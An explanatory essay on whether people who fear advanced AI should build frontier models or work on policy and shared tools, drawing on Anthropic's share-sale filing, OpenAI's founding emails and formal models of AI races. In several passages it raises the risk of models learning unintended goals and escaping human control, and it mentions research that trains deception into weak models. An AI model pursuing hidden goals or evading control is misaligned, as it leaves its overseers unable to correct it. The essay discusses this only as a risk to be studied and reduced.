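# Whether AI developers should build frontier systems or work for political and institutional change

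## What are the options, and what does each cost?

People who fear advanced AI disagree about how they should use their money or careers. Some build frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest general capability of their time. A small number of companies make these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and several of their founders have said publicly that the technology could end in catastrophe. Others with the same fear think building is the wrong response, and work on laws, regulators and public opinion. Some write tests and tools for every developer to use.

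The most expensive option is to run a *capabilities organisation*, whose main work is making AI systems more capable. This takes staff, computing power and capital. Anthropic is an example. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, and it sells access to a family of models called Claude.

*Political and institutional work* means lobbying, election spending, public campaigning, litigation for change, and founding or reforming regulators, standards and oversight bodies. The Center for AI Policy, a small group in Washington, did this kind of work for about two years before it ran out of money and closed. Its staff held more than 400 meetings with congressional offices and drafted a model law that would have introduced licences and independent audits.

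*Shared infrastructure* means tools, protocols, tests, data, models or computing power that one organization provides for many developers to use. For example, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, gives away Inspect, a software toolkit that any developer or outside tester can use to run the same tests on different models.

### How developers train a frontier model, and why some people fear the result

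A frontier model is a neural network, a program with an enormous number of adjustable numerical settings. In the longest stage of training, the program predicts the next fragment of a text, compares its prediction with the real one, and adjusts its settings slightly to reduce the error. It does this trillions of times. Later stages reward it for good answers and finished tasks. Results have improved fairly predictably as developers added data and computing power (or "compute"), so each generation has tended to need more chips than the last. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. Besides the final training run, a company also pays for failed experiments and for the chips that run the model for customers.

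Developers train a model's behaviour rather than writing it line by line, and they cannot be certain what goals the model learns in the process. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, describes the danger as an irreversible loss of human control. On this account, the danger grows with capability because stronger models are more likely to pursue unintended goals and are harder to contain. Gan divides the risk into a part that builds up each month a capable model is in use and a part that comes with each gain in capability. Slowing development does not remove the second part.

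People still disagree about how likely any of this is, but the worry has reached investors. *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026) reported that Anthropic warned in its share-sale filing that "no single insurer" may be able to cover an AI catastrophe. But in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thought the company was playing down the danger in the same filing to sound normal. The filing is weak evidence either way, since lawyers write such warnings largely to protect the company from lawsuits.

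### The price of building

Outsiders mostly had to guess at a frontier company's finances until Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (26 October 2026). A US company files this document before it first sells shares to the public.

Readers of Anthropic's S-1 reached different totals. Mowshowitz counted $141 billion raised and $131 billion still on hand, while Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, put cash and short-term investments at $122 billion. By these figures, Anthropic had spent only $10 billion to $19 billion more than it earned. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, had written in the middle of the year that Anthropic had "deployed" $126.8 billion, but most of that money was still unspent. On 20 November, Anthropic (2026) announced that its share sale had closed, bringing in further gross proceeds of about $119.5 billion. Nearly $2 billion of this went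 to existing shareholders. About $26 billion came from seven chip and cloud companies, including Nvidia, Google and Microsoft, some of which also sell compute to Anthropic.

Anthropic's spending commitments are far larger. The October filing left the total blank, so readers added up the contracts. Tully found seven worth $630 billion, and Mowshowitz put the total at roughly $800 billion. A week later Anthropic gave its own figure, which Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes as approximately $895.4 billion over about two decades, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports a further $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated compute payments outside that figure, which brings the total to more than $1 trillion.

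Companies sign such long contracts because compute at short notice costs much more. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company mainly blamed the price of short-term compute. Nolan also reports that Anthropic had $146.6 billion in liquidity at the end of September, including an available credit line, which is about a sixth of the $895.4 billion.

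Revenue has to cover the rest. It grew from $41 million in 2023 to $4.6 billion in 2025, according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026), and the third quarter of 2026 alone brought in $17 billion. But Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, estimates that Anthropic needs hundreds of billions of dollars a year to recoup what it has promised. Tully classes 70 percent of the $630 billion as non-cancellable, so Anthropic must pay it whether or not it uses the machines. Its customers, however, can leave when they like, as Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

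For someone who wants to build carefully, those contracts probably matter more than the entry price. If the company concludes in 2028 that it should stop training stronger models, it will still owe most of the rent, and it will need competitive products to pay it.

PitchBook put Anthropic's annual recurring revenue at 37 cents for every dollar of capital, compared with 16 cents at OpenAI, so Anthropic isn't an extravagant example of a frontier developer. Google DeepMind can draw on Google's income, an option no new founder has.

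### The price of the alternatives

An advocacy group spends most of its money on people. A group with ten staff, at an assumed $200,000 each including rent and overheads, costs $2 million a year. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) covers the first six months of 2026, when that expense averaged about $49 million a day. The group's annual budget would have paid for about one hour. Spending on elections is far higher than spending on meetings with staffers, but it is still small compared with the cost of a data centre.

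The comparison covers cost but not effect. A good law binds every developer in the country, including those that never cared about safety, and no company can achieve that by training a better model. But a campaign can also spend its $2 million and change nothing. Most of the Center for AI Policy's value lay in relationships that might have proved useful later, so even its own staff could not say how much it had achieved.

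The cost of shared infrastructure depends on the kind, so anyone who proposes it as the cheap alternative needs to specify which kind they mean. A few engineers can write and maintain a testing toolkit. The British government put £100 million into the taskforce that later became the AI Security Institute, enough for a serious technical staff and some compute. A public computing centre that could train frontier models would cost roughly as much as a private one, because it needs the same chips and electricity.

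### Who is choosing

"Build or campaign?" is a different question for a founder, a company, an employee and a donor.

Founders decide whether another capabilities organisation should exist. They have to judge whether it would displace a less careful developer or merely add one more competitor, whether rivals would copy its safety practices (a hope Anthropic calls a "race to the top"), and how much control they would keep. A company owned by Anthropic's seven founders will hold a special share with 50.1 percent of the voting power on most shareholder matters, while a separate trust can elect a majority of the board. However, voting control does not release a developer from its compute contracts.

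A company that already builds frontier systems has to decide how to divide its compute. Gan's paper models this decision. In its baseline, 50 percent of compute goes to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers, and any extra safety research must take compute from one of the other two. If it comes from customers, they get less service, but new capabilities arrive on the same dates. If it comes from capability research, new capabilities arrive later, so safety knowledge has longer to accumulate before each one, but customers wait longer for better models.

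In Gan's baseline, research speed rises with the square root of compute. If a company cuts capability research from 50 to 45 percent of its compute and gives the difference to safety, safety's share doubles from 5 to 10 percent, while capability research slows by only about 5 percent (the square root of 45/50 is about 0.95).

Whether safety work should take compute from customers or capability research depends on what happens to the research chips once the frontier stops advancing. If customers can use them at once, delay does substantial harm, and the compute should come from customers. If customers would end up with less than about 63.5 percent of all compute, capability research should contribute too. Gan adds that one frontier company's 2026 accounts show at least 73 percent of its compute spending going to uses other than serving paying customers. With so large a research share, taking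 compute from capability research does less harm than taking it from customers, even if customers could use every chip freed from research.

In the baseline, customer-funded safety work, much of it done early, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 51, or from 25 to 14 for someone who starts out less worried. Gan chose the starting risks as scenarios, so the size of the drop follows from the assumptions and is not a forecast. The model's three shares add up to one, leaving nothing for lobbying or for tools that rivals could use, so a company can't use it to judge whether its next billion dollars would do more good outside the company.

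An employee's choice depends on who would otherwise do the job. If a frontier company can fill the post in a month with someone just as able, taking it changes little, for good or ill, unless the applicant would do something there that the other person would not. One hire at a ten-person advocacy group, by contrast, is a tenth of the staff. The choice is also easier to reverse for an employee, who can resign, than for a company with two decades of contracts.

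The choice is most lopsided for donors. A gift of $10 million would fund the imaginary ten-person group for five years, but would have been less than 0.01% of Anthropic's November share sale. It is too late for donors to influence frontier companies by giving them money, as the foundation Open Philanthropy could in 2017, when it granted OpenAI $30 million and received a seat on its board.

### What the options compete for besides money

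Few people understand both how frontier models work and how legislatures work, and a frontier company can usually pay them more. The Center for AI Policy hired too fast, put people in jobs that did not suit them and ran short of technical expertise. These are the problems one would expect if companies were hiring most of the qualified people, though a single group's troubles don't prove a general shortage.

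Leaders' attention is even scarcer. The chief executive who can speak with some authority to a senator about the risks also has to negotiate for data centres and answer to shareholders.

Advocates can also lose their political independence. If they take a company's money or own its shares, fewer people may believe their advice, even if it is exactly the same as before, and hiring more staff won't restore that trust.

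Time may be the tightest constraint. Rijo reports that in November's amendment to the filing, Anthropic told investors it might "imminently" reach a threshold in its own safety policy for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". A company selling shares has reasons to exaggerate its progress, but also legal reasons not to make false claims. If the statement is even roughly right, a law that takes four years to pass will govern systems very different from those its drafters had in mind.

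### Combining them, and in what order

No one has to choose a single option permanently. A company can sell models and use the revenue to pay for lobbying for regulation and releasing its testing tools. Anthropic's third-quarter accounts include a $2 billion non-cash charge for a programme that matches its employees' donations, a thousand times the ten-person group's annual budget. But little of this money may reach lobbyists, because US donors cannot deduct gifts to groups whose main work is lobbying, and many foundations and corporate matching schemes cannot give to them at all. Research is easier to fund this way.

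The order matters because some moves are much harder to undo than others. An organisation that starts with advocacy or shared tools keeps its independence and can still change course, but it may wait too long to build, because the price of entry has risen from millions to tens of billions of dollars within a decade. Starting with a company brings money, expertise and a hearing in government, but also investors, fixed payments and a business that the founders' own preferred laws might hurt. In 2023, when Anthropic had $41 million of revenue, it could have stopped building and its backers would have survived the loss. Stopping in December 2026 would mean finding someone else to take over several hundred billion dollars of contracts.

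## Why have people who fear AI chosen to build it?

People who fear AI and build it anyway have given six main reasons. They say that others would build it regardless, and that safety researchers need to study the strongest models. They argue that a leading company can get its rivals to adopt better practices, and that governments will listen to it. They also say that the benefits are too large to give up, and that an authoritarian state might take the lead if companies in democracies held back. Founders tend to give several of these reasons together, but each rests on its own premises, and some of them conflict.

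### OpenAI and the replacement argument

On 25 May 2015, Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", and OpenAI launched that December. The exchange became public through a lawsuit Musk later brought, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects it with the emails that followed.

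The *replacement argument* is that frontier AI will be built anyway, so it is better for careful people to be among the builders. Anthropic has made this argument in a passage that Lawfare quotes, calling its work "a calculated bet" that it is better for safety-focused developers to be at the frontier than to leave it to others. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that if one company does not build powerful AI, others will do so "nearly as fast".

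The case for building depends heavily on whether others would develop the technology nearly as soon anyway. If staying out would delay it by several years, there would be time for research and laws. A careful builder also has to make the outcome safer, and a new company rarely replaces an existing one. Google kept developing AI after OpenAI was founded, so OpenAI could help only by building the technology first or by changing what Google did. Whether a new company lowers the total risk therefore depends on how much care it adds and how much it speeds up development.

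OpenAI's founders also wanted to spread power. Google had bought the AI company DeepMind in 2014, and Musk feared that DeepMind would win with what he called its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Greg Brockman, another co-founder, wrote in March 2016 that many AI agents of about equal ability could restrain any one bad actor. This is hard to reconcile with Altman's hope of being first, because the first developer to succeed would have no equal for a while.

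OpenAI's founders hoped that publishing their work would help. But in January 2016, three weeks after the launch, a correspondent warned Musk that openness might make the world less safe. Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, answered that it would make sense to share less as AI came closer. He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy for the time being, for recruiting, and Musk agreed.

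OpenAI's 2015 plans included restraints. Altman proposed a nonprofit structure and a bylaw requiring the board's consent before the lab released any technology that might endanger humanity. He also promised to "aggressively support all regulation", but wanted to delay a public letter on the subject until the lab was running.

### Did OpenAI start the race it feared?

A founder who enters the AI race to make it safer also intensifies it. OpenAI did so almost at once. On launch day, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make massive counteroffers to everyone on the team, and OpenAI raised the founding staff's salaries by $100,000 each, to $275,000. By February, Musk was writing that OpenAI had to hire the best people in the world or "get whipped by Deepmind". A commenter on the *OpenAI Email Archives* blamed Musk for dramatically heating up the race, saying DeepMind had previously had no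 real competition.

OpenAI's published research on scaling laws and GPT-3 also helped to show other developers, including Google, what to build. Scaling laws predict how much a model improves with more data and computing power. Several OpenAI researchers who later helped to found Anthropic worked them out in 2019. The same team led the work on GPT-3, which Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes as arguably the first modern large language model.

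Nobody can say how much sooner this brought powerful AI. Sutskever estimated in 2017 that Google's Brain research group had around 100,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that train most models), compared with OpenAI's 600. Someone would probably have tried much larger models within a few years, but that is a weaker claim than "nearly as fast".

The replacement argument has also become truer because people acted on it. Each new company gave the next worried founder less reason to think that staying out would slow AI development. Lawfare reports that Amodei left OpenAI because he feared it did not take AI's downsides seriously enough. Musk started another competitor, xAI, in March 2023, the same month he signed an open letter calling for a pause in training stronger models.

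*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) rejects the idea that any AI future is inevitable, arguing that technologies develop in the directions that make money and that regulation changes which uses are profitable. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, the safety researcher Nate Soares (So8res, 2026) is unsure whether it is moral to build a deadly technology because one could do it more safely than the competition. But he argues that anyone who does build it has an even greater responsibility to change the circumstances.

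This seems right, so the replacement argument might excuse building under present conditions, but not treating those conditions as fixed. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, made much the same complaint about Amodei's January essay, which he read as a commitment to racing that ruled out trying much else.

### Why OpenAI decided it needed billions

In June 2017 Sutskever explained to Musk why a small lab could no longer keep up. A large cluster of computers had once let researchers run more experiments but not bigger ones, so a university lab could compete with Google. Engineers had since learned to join hundreds of chips together, so an experiment 100 times larger could run in about the same time. Sutskever attributed 95 percent of progress to running big experiments quickly. He estimated that a lab now needed a cluster at least 10 to 100 times larger than before to compete.

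A month later Sutskever asked to go from 600 GPUs to 5,000, which would cost up to $12 million to buy and $5 million to $6 million to run over the next year. Spending would then have to rise exponentially. He thought OpenAI could eventually build AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI about as capable as people at most intellectual work) with less than $10 billion of hardware. The commitments that Anthropic disclosed in November 2026 were about ninety times that amount. Sutskever also wrote that OpenAI needed the best results in the field every year and "an overwhelming hardware advantage", a much larger aim than being a counterweight to Google.

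Donations could not pay for building frontier systems. *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that the nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from others. It also says the founders realised in early 2017 that they would need "billions of dollars per year". Their emails from that summer give lower figures, and Musk wrote in December 2018 that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". OpenAI published this account while defending its move to a for-profit structure in court, so it had a reason to make the change look unavoidable. Still, Sutskever was right that costs would rise, and if anything he was too cautious.

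OpenAI (2024) published more emails that December in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. In July 2017 Musk forwarded an article about China's AI plans as "another reason to change course". Brockman replied that OpenAI should be a nonprofit until the end of 2017, a for-profit company from 2018, and a government project at some later date.

The founders then fell out over who would run the company. Musk wanted initial control, and Sutskever and Brockman refused because they feared an "AGI dictatorship", which all the founders had also feared from DeepMind. The two also admitted that the prospect of financial return had been driving their decisions in the talks. PC Gamer's *I read every document in the Musk vs Altman case* quotes a note from August 2017, apparently Brockman's, containing the question "What will take me to $1B?" By 2017 the founders stood to gain a great deal from believing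 that they had to build, though none of this shows that their fear was insincere.

In January 2018 Brockman was still writing that OpenAI should not risk destroying the world in a close race, because "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". He also wanted OpenAI to keep other developers honest "via leading by example". Anthropic later built much of its strategy on that second idea.

### Anthropic's argument from research

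Anthropic's 2023 statement rests mostly on the needs of safety research. Its reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. AI may transform the world within about a decade, because more computing power predictably yields better models.
2. No one knows how to train very powerful systems to behave well reliably.
3. Progress on such problems comes mainly from experiment, and some of the most serious failures may appear only in systems of near-human ability.
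4. Some proposed remedies work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model corrects its own answers against written principles. Another is debate, in which models argue against each other to help a human judge them.
5. Researchers need to retrain these models and study their internal workings, which a customer with remote access cannot do.
6. Some organisation that puts safety first must therefore develop large models itself.

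Anthropic acknowledged that such research could speed up the technology it was meant to make safe. It generally did not publish work on capabilities. It trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research, but did not release it to the public until the gap between Claude and the best public models was smaller.

The last step is the weakest, because researchers can get access to a strong model without owning one, let alone leading the field. Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone with enough chips can inspect and retrain those models, although they are usually less capable than the best closed ones. Some research also doesn't need a strong model. In 2023, Anthropic's own researchers had already traced some of the internal mechanisms of small language models, and they planned to train deception and other bad traits into models too weak to do harm.

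Outsiders can also work inside a company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with access like that of employees. A researcher with such access would have much of what, according to the 2023 statement, only a builder could have, though someone would still have to build the model and let the researcher in.

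In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) explains the move to METR, an independent evaluator, by arguing that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety. This is one person's judgement, but Benton had the access that is central to the argument for working inside a frontier company.

Amodei wrote in September that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about alignment. Studying them for that purpose would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. If he is right, strong models do matter for safety research, but the models Anthropic had when it published its 2023 statement were less useful than the statement implied. A researcher who gets a strong model six months after the leader also loses only six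 months, so Amodei's argument supports staying close to the frontier more than leading.

In its 2023 statement, Anthropic also described how its role would depend on how hard AI safety turns out to be. If safety is easy, the company would help AI's benefits arrive sooner. If it is hard but solvable, the company would find and spread safe methods. If it is essentially unsolvable, the company would gather the evidence and "sound the alarm". An unsolvable problem might look like an easy one until very powerful systems exist, so Anthropic said it should assume the problem could be unsolvable unless it had sufficient evidence otherwise.

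This framework is sensible for an organisation that can afford to stop, but a company with hundreds of billions of dollars in compute contracts would find it very expensive to sound the alarm. In *Anthropic*, a page of notes on the statement, Matuschak objected that it did not discuss anyone's incentives, even though founders, funders and employees would all have strong ones to accelerate. Anthropic did concede that its work might bias its view of AI progress. In *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, Thompson (2026) says he thinks the bias is larger, and that the company's belief in its own commitment to safety lets it feel justified in favouring its business aggressively.

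### How rivals are supposed to follow

Matuschak also asked why other labs would take any notice of Anthropic's safety work. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives the fullest answer so far. Other companies can adopt safety techniques once Anthropic publishes them. Responsible practices attract staff, and sometimes customers and good press, so rivals have a reason to match them. Published analyses of risk help the public oversee the whole industry. Amodei calls these effects together a *race to the top*.

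When a candidate with several job offers chooses Anthropic because of some practice, X, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates have done so, he writes, those companies "become much more interested in X".

This mechanism is plausible because skilled researchers are scarce and losing them hurts a company. But candidates have to be able to see the practice and care about it, and the rival has to be able to afford it. A published safety policy or a well-funded research team meets these conditions, but giving up months of sales does so much less easily. Visible, fairly cheap practices would therefore probably spread this way, while expensive ones would spread slowly, if at all. Amodei doesn't say how many practices have spread, but even CA23 (2026), a harsh critic, concedes in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* that Anthropic has probably improved some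 of its competitors' safety practices.

In October 2026 Amodei defended the strategy against Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI by listing nine decisions that had cost Anthropic money. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Anthropic had its powerful Mythos-class models in February but did not release them generally until June, when stronger safeguards against cyberattacks were ready. Amodei thought the wait had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that the nine decisions were costly but thought other considerations had forced several of them. Costly decisions are good evidence that Anthropic means what it says, but they do not show that anyone copied them.

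Amodei acknowledges "a real tension": a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, but being ahead also accelerates the field. He denies that the race to the top means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. CA23 thinks Anthropic is in effect following a similar plan: race to build the most capable AI it believes it can control, use its lead for safety research, and then build far more powerful systems. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced a joint statement similarly accusing Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first.

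These readings are hard to tell apart from outside, because a company that wants to be copied and a company that wants to win both try to get ahead. The difference is that a company that wants to be copied could accept second place. In November Amodei wrote that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that is not leading. Weeks earlier, Calvin had criticised Anthropic for saying that "you can't do safety from second place", and Amodei agreed that the company could have handled the remark better.

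People also dispute what Anthropic first promised. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, alleges that Anthropic's leaders repeatedly gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would release only "second-best" models. If this is true, the original theory required much less of the company than the present one does.

### A voice in policy

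Founders of a frontier developer may hope to win better laws, because the company knows things about its models that lawmakers need to know. For this to work, officials have to listen, and the founders have to keep asking for rules that protect the public even when those rules hurt the business. Brockman wrote in 2018 that governments often mistrusted advice from companies, and he hoped that OpenAI, because it was a nonprofit, could offer more trusted and unbiased advice.

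Anthropic supported SB 53, a California safety law, and Amodei counts this among the nine costly decisions. CA23 lists policy influence among the better arguments for Anthropic's commercial success. But Amodei judged in January 2026 that US policymakers had largely rejected both the export controls and the regulation Anthropic had pressed for. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he later compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. If institutions are that slow, anyone who wants good laws should start pushing for them early, whether or not they also start a company.

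### The benefits of AI

Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he argues that not building AI would deprive people of such cures.

The argument that starting an AI company would help patients fits badly with the replacement argument, which says other companies would build powerful AI nearly as fast anyway. In that case, patients would lose very little if one company stayed out. They would lose a lot only if that company were speeding up the whole field, with all the risks that brings. A founder therefore can't rely fully on both arguments when deciding whether to start a company.

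The benefits of AI are a stronger argument against a worldwide halt, and Amodei mostly uses them that way. Even then, they have to be weighed against the danger, and since September he has argued for slowing down. Some of the benefits may not require frontier general-purpose models. Anthropic noted in 2023 that AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, was already speeding up biology.

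### Keeping authoritarian states from leading

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argues that if every company in the democracies stopped building frontier AI, authoritarian countries would keep going, because nobody could enforce an agreement on them. He proposes denying those countries advanced chips and the machines that make them. This would slow those countries by a few years and give democracies time to build more carefully, while common rules governed the race among their own companies.

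Anthropic has described two possible futures. In one, the United States protects its advantage in computing power, democracies set the norms for AI, and talks with China about safety have their best chance of success. In the other, Chinese companies catch up with or overtake American ones, and the best models enable automated repression on a huge scale.

The argument assumes that a lead can last, that it translates into power, and that the leading government will control its AI and remain democratic. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the rest of the argument "more asserted than demonstrated". It is unclear how a small advantage in models would become military dominance, since manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. If AI is powerful enough to make those factors irrelevant, Bauschard sees little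 reason to assume that the United States would still control it.

Politicians and companies often use the same rivalry as a reason to avoid regulation. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, tests the premises behind this argument: that deregulation gives a country a lasting lead, that rules greatly slow innovation, and that faster innovation makes a country safer. Abiri reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months.

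More recent evidence supports this. Constantin reports that in October 2026 Anthropic described China's GLM-5.3 as nearly matching Mythos at exploiting software flaws, about eight months after Anthropic first had models of that class. The comparison covers only one skill, but that skill was the reason Anthropic delayed Mythos's release.

Abiri is less convincing on the effects of regulation, noting that environmental standards did not kill the car industry. Some AI rules, though, would be designed to slow frontier training. The critique applies only partly to Amodei, who wants regulation and a slower pace. Its point about short leads does apply to him, because a lead of a few months leaves little time for caution.

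Amodei would reply that better export controls would lengthen the buffer. Perhaps they would, but the buffer would then come from a law, which an advocacy group can lobby for without training a model. A new American developer adds less than it may seem, because the country already has several. It may even help developers that are behind, since they can train their own systems on a stronger model's answers (distillation).

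### Builders who reasoned differently

DeepMind's founders could hardly have relied on the replacement argument when they started in 2010, five years before OpenAI, because few people were seriously trying to build general AI and most researchers thought it very distant. Yet by 2011 Shane Legg, one of the founders, was publicly warning that AI might be the greatest risk of the century. DeepMind aimed to solve intelligence and then use it to solve other problems, especially scientific ones. When the founders sold the company to Google, they asked for an ethics board to oversee the technology. They were relying on one careful group with a long lead, and Musk feared that concentration of power.

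Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which announced that it would sell nothing before its first product, a safe superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person). The founders wanted to protect the work from commercial pressure. A company with no products and few public practices gives its rivals little to copy, so this plan leaves little room for a race to the top. The plan also meant forgoing revenue from customers, although Sutskever had told Musk in 2017 that OpenAI would need large amounts of capital to build safe AGI.

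## When does one more careful developer lower the risk?

Whether a careful new developer lowers the total risk depends on how much care it adds and how much it speeds up the race. Researchers have built simple models to compare these two effects. The models can't establish the size of the real risk, but they help show what a founder has to believe for entering to make sense.

### A race in which care costs speed

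*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn level of skill and chooses how much care to take, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its skill minus its care, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The outcome then depends only on the winner's care. If the winner chose 0.7, the project has a 70 percent chance of success and a 30 percent chance of disaster.

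A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus the team's "enmity". A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Each team chooses the level of care that suits it best, given what the others are doing. Suppose no team knows how skilled any team is, including itself. A team that takes slightly less care is slightly more likely to win, which matters more to it if its enmity is high. Taking less care also makes a win more dangerous, but each of *n* equally placed teams wins only one time in *n*. So the more teams there are, the less each one loses by taking less care. In equilibrium, every team's care equals the maximum possible skill divided by the product of enmity and the number of teams, capped at 1.

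The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with the maximum skill set to 2, which means that the highest possible skill gives a team twice the advantage that dropping every precaution would.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own skill | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
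| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

More enmity never makes disaster less likely. Adding teams makes it more likely in all of these cases except when teams know only their own skill and skill matters a great deal. In that case, only low-skilled teams take risks, and they seldom win when there are many teams. With a maximum skill of 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3 percent with two teams to about 1 percent with five.

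In this model, knowing rivals' progress increases the risk because a team that learns a rival is close behind has to cut corners to stay ahead. But teams may also learn that they are far apart and have less reason to cut corners. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds both effects in a model of states developing a dangerous military technology.

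*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives a stronger reason to prefer openness. It models two companies that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. A company that can hide its progress for a while can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, so it has more reason to break an informal truce. Teams in the 2013 model choose their level of care only once, so they can't respond to each other as real companies can. The later result is therefore probably the better guide for a developer that hopes to slow down alongside its rivals.

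In the 2013 model, all the teams have the same values and competition determines how much care they take, so no team is inherently more careful than the others. A founder who enters for the sake of safety is betting that their company will be an exception.

### The arithmetic of entry

Five quantities are enough for a rough account of that bet:

- *r* is the risk of catastrophe if an existing developer wins.
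- *c* is the risk if the careful entrant wins.
- *w* is the entrant's chance of winning.
- *s* is the risk that a faster race adds, whoever wins.
- *a* is the cut in rivals' risk because they imitate the entrant or because it helps to bring about better policy.

Without the entrant, the risk is *r*. With it, the risk is *c* + *s* if the entrant wins and *r* + *s* − *a* if a rival does. Weighting these by their chances and subtracting *r* gives:

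**change in risk = *w*(*c* − *r*) + *s* − (1 − *w*)*a***

Entry helps if the answer is negative. Nobody knows the real numbers, but suppose for illustration that *r* is 20 percent, *c* is 10 percent and *w* is 30 percent. The entrant is half as dangerous as its rivals but wins only 30 percent of the time, so its care lowers the total risk by just 3 percentage points. If the rivals learn nothing from it (*a* = 0), entry helps only if the faster race adds less than 3 points of risk.

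If the entrant's example or lobbying cuts its rivals' risk by 2 points, the overall risk falls by another 1.4 points, because a rival wins 70 percent of the time. This raises the limit on *s* to 4.4 points.

The case for entering weakens quickly as *c* approaches *r*. If the careful company would still fail 18 percent of the time, its care would lower the risk by only 0.6 percentage points, and a slight acceleration would cancel that reduction. Imitation would help little, because rivals who copied everything the entrant did would only become as safe as the entrant. Better policy could still help, but people can work on policy without training a model.

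So someone who thinks that nobody knows how to control very powerful AI, and that a conscientious company would fail almost as often as a careless one, should not start an AI company. They might put *r* at 80 percent and *c* at 78 percent. This view is common among people who want AI development to stop, and it explains why evidence that a company's staff are sincere often doesn't move them.

### What each side disputes

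People who accept the replacement argument think *s* is small, because others would build the technology nearly as fast anyway. The commenter in *Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?* says it does "at least a little", but not by much, and adds that Anthropic probably makes its rivals release products with less care. Even a company that ignores catastrophic risk has reasons to delay an insecure or buggy product, but those reasons count for less when a competitor might release first.

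Formal models suggest that *s* could be much larger. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models companies that compete for a commercial prize and share the danger of catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe is 53 percent with two companies, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four or five. In the model, the total danger at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of companies, so the increase comes entirely from companies racing harder. An extra company gives the others one more rival to take the prize from, and each company counts a smaller share of the danger as its own. Two companies put 11 percent of their compute into capability research, three put in 50 percent, and four put in 95 percent, the most the model allows.

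A jump of 22 points would far outweigh the benefits in the worked example. But Gan took the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fitted the model so that three companies race at the speed in that scenario. The companies in the model are also equally careful, so the figures show what one more ordinary competitor might do, and a careful one would have to be better than that.

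Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar result with a different model. In it, companies divide a limited pool of resources between speed and safety, and when more companies share the pool, more of it goes into speed. Above a certain number of companies, all of them keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, because a catastrophe would hit each company whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

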